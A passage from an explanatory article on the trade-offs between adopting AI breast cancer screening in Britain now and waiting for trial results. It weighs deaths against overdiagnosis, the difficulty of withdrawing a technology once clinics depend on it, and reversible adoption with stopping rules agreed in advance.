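Waiting for trial results has drawbacks. Fiona Gilbert, who co-leads EDITH, told the BBC that there is a "huge shortfall" of radiologists and that the number of imaging examinations is growing by 8% a year, which would double it in nine years. The British health department hopes that AI could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists, according to IET's *NHS launches major trial to test AI in early breast cancer detection*. Webb and colleagues add that long, expensive trials discourage companies from developing new screening tests. If EDITH's final results arrive in 2032, eleven years will have passed since the 2021 review, and the software will have changed many times.

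Delay could also lead to avoidable deaths. Screening prevents about 1,300 breast cancer deaths a year in Britain. If AI could prevent 5% more, waiting six years would mean about 390 more deaths. But if AI also overdiagnosed one woman in every 4,000 screened, waiting would spare about 3,150 women an unnecessary diagnosis. Nobody knows whether either assumption is close to the truth, which is the main reason to run the trials.

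The main argument for waiting is that a technology is hard to withdraw once clinics have paid for it and organised their work around it. Computer-aided detection, for example, remained in wide use in the United States after a large study found that it made radiologists' reading less accurate. The responses to the prostate consultation suggest that public support can make withdrawal even harder.

AI could be particularly hard to withdraw because of its effect on staffing. If a programme uses AI to let one radiologist do the work of two, and then trains or hires fewer radiologists, it may be unable to return to double reading. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* warns that EDITH will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

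The case for adopting AI soon is strongest where the aim is to save radiologists' time without finding more cancers, because good accuracy studies may then be enough. The shortage of radiologists does not justify accepting a higher detection rate without evidence that it helps, because additional cancers create more work for surgeons, pathologists and radiologists.

For tests that do find more disease, LabMedica reports that the screening committee favours reversible adoption as a compromise. A health service introduces the test in phases while data on deaths accumulate, and decides in advance what results would lead it to continue or stop. For example, a breast screening programme could agree to raise the software's threshold or return to double reading if interval cancers had not fallen by the second round and total diagnoses were still higher than before. To keep to that plan, it would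 need a contract it could end and enough radiologists to take the work back.
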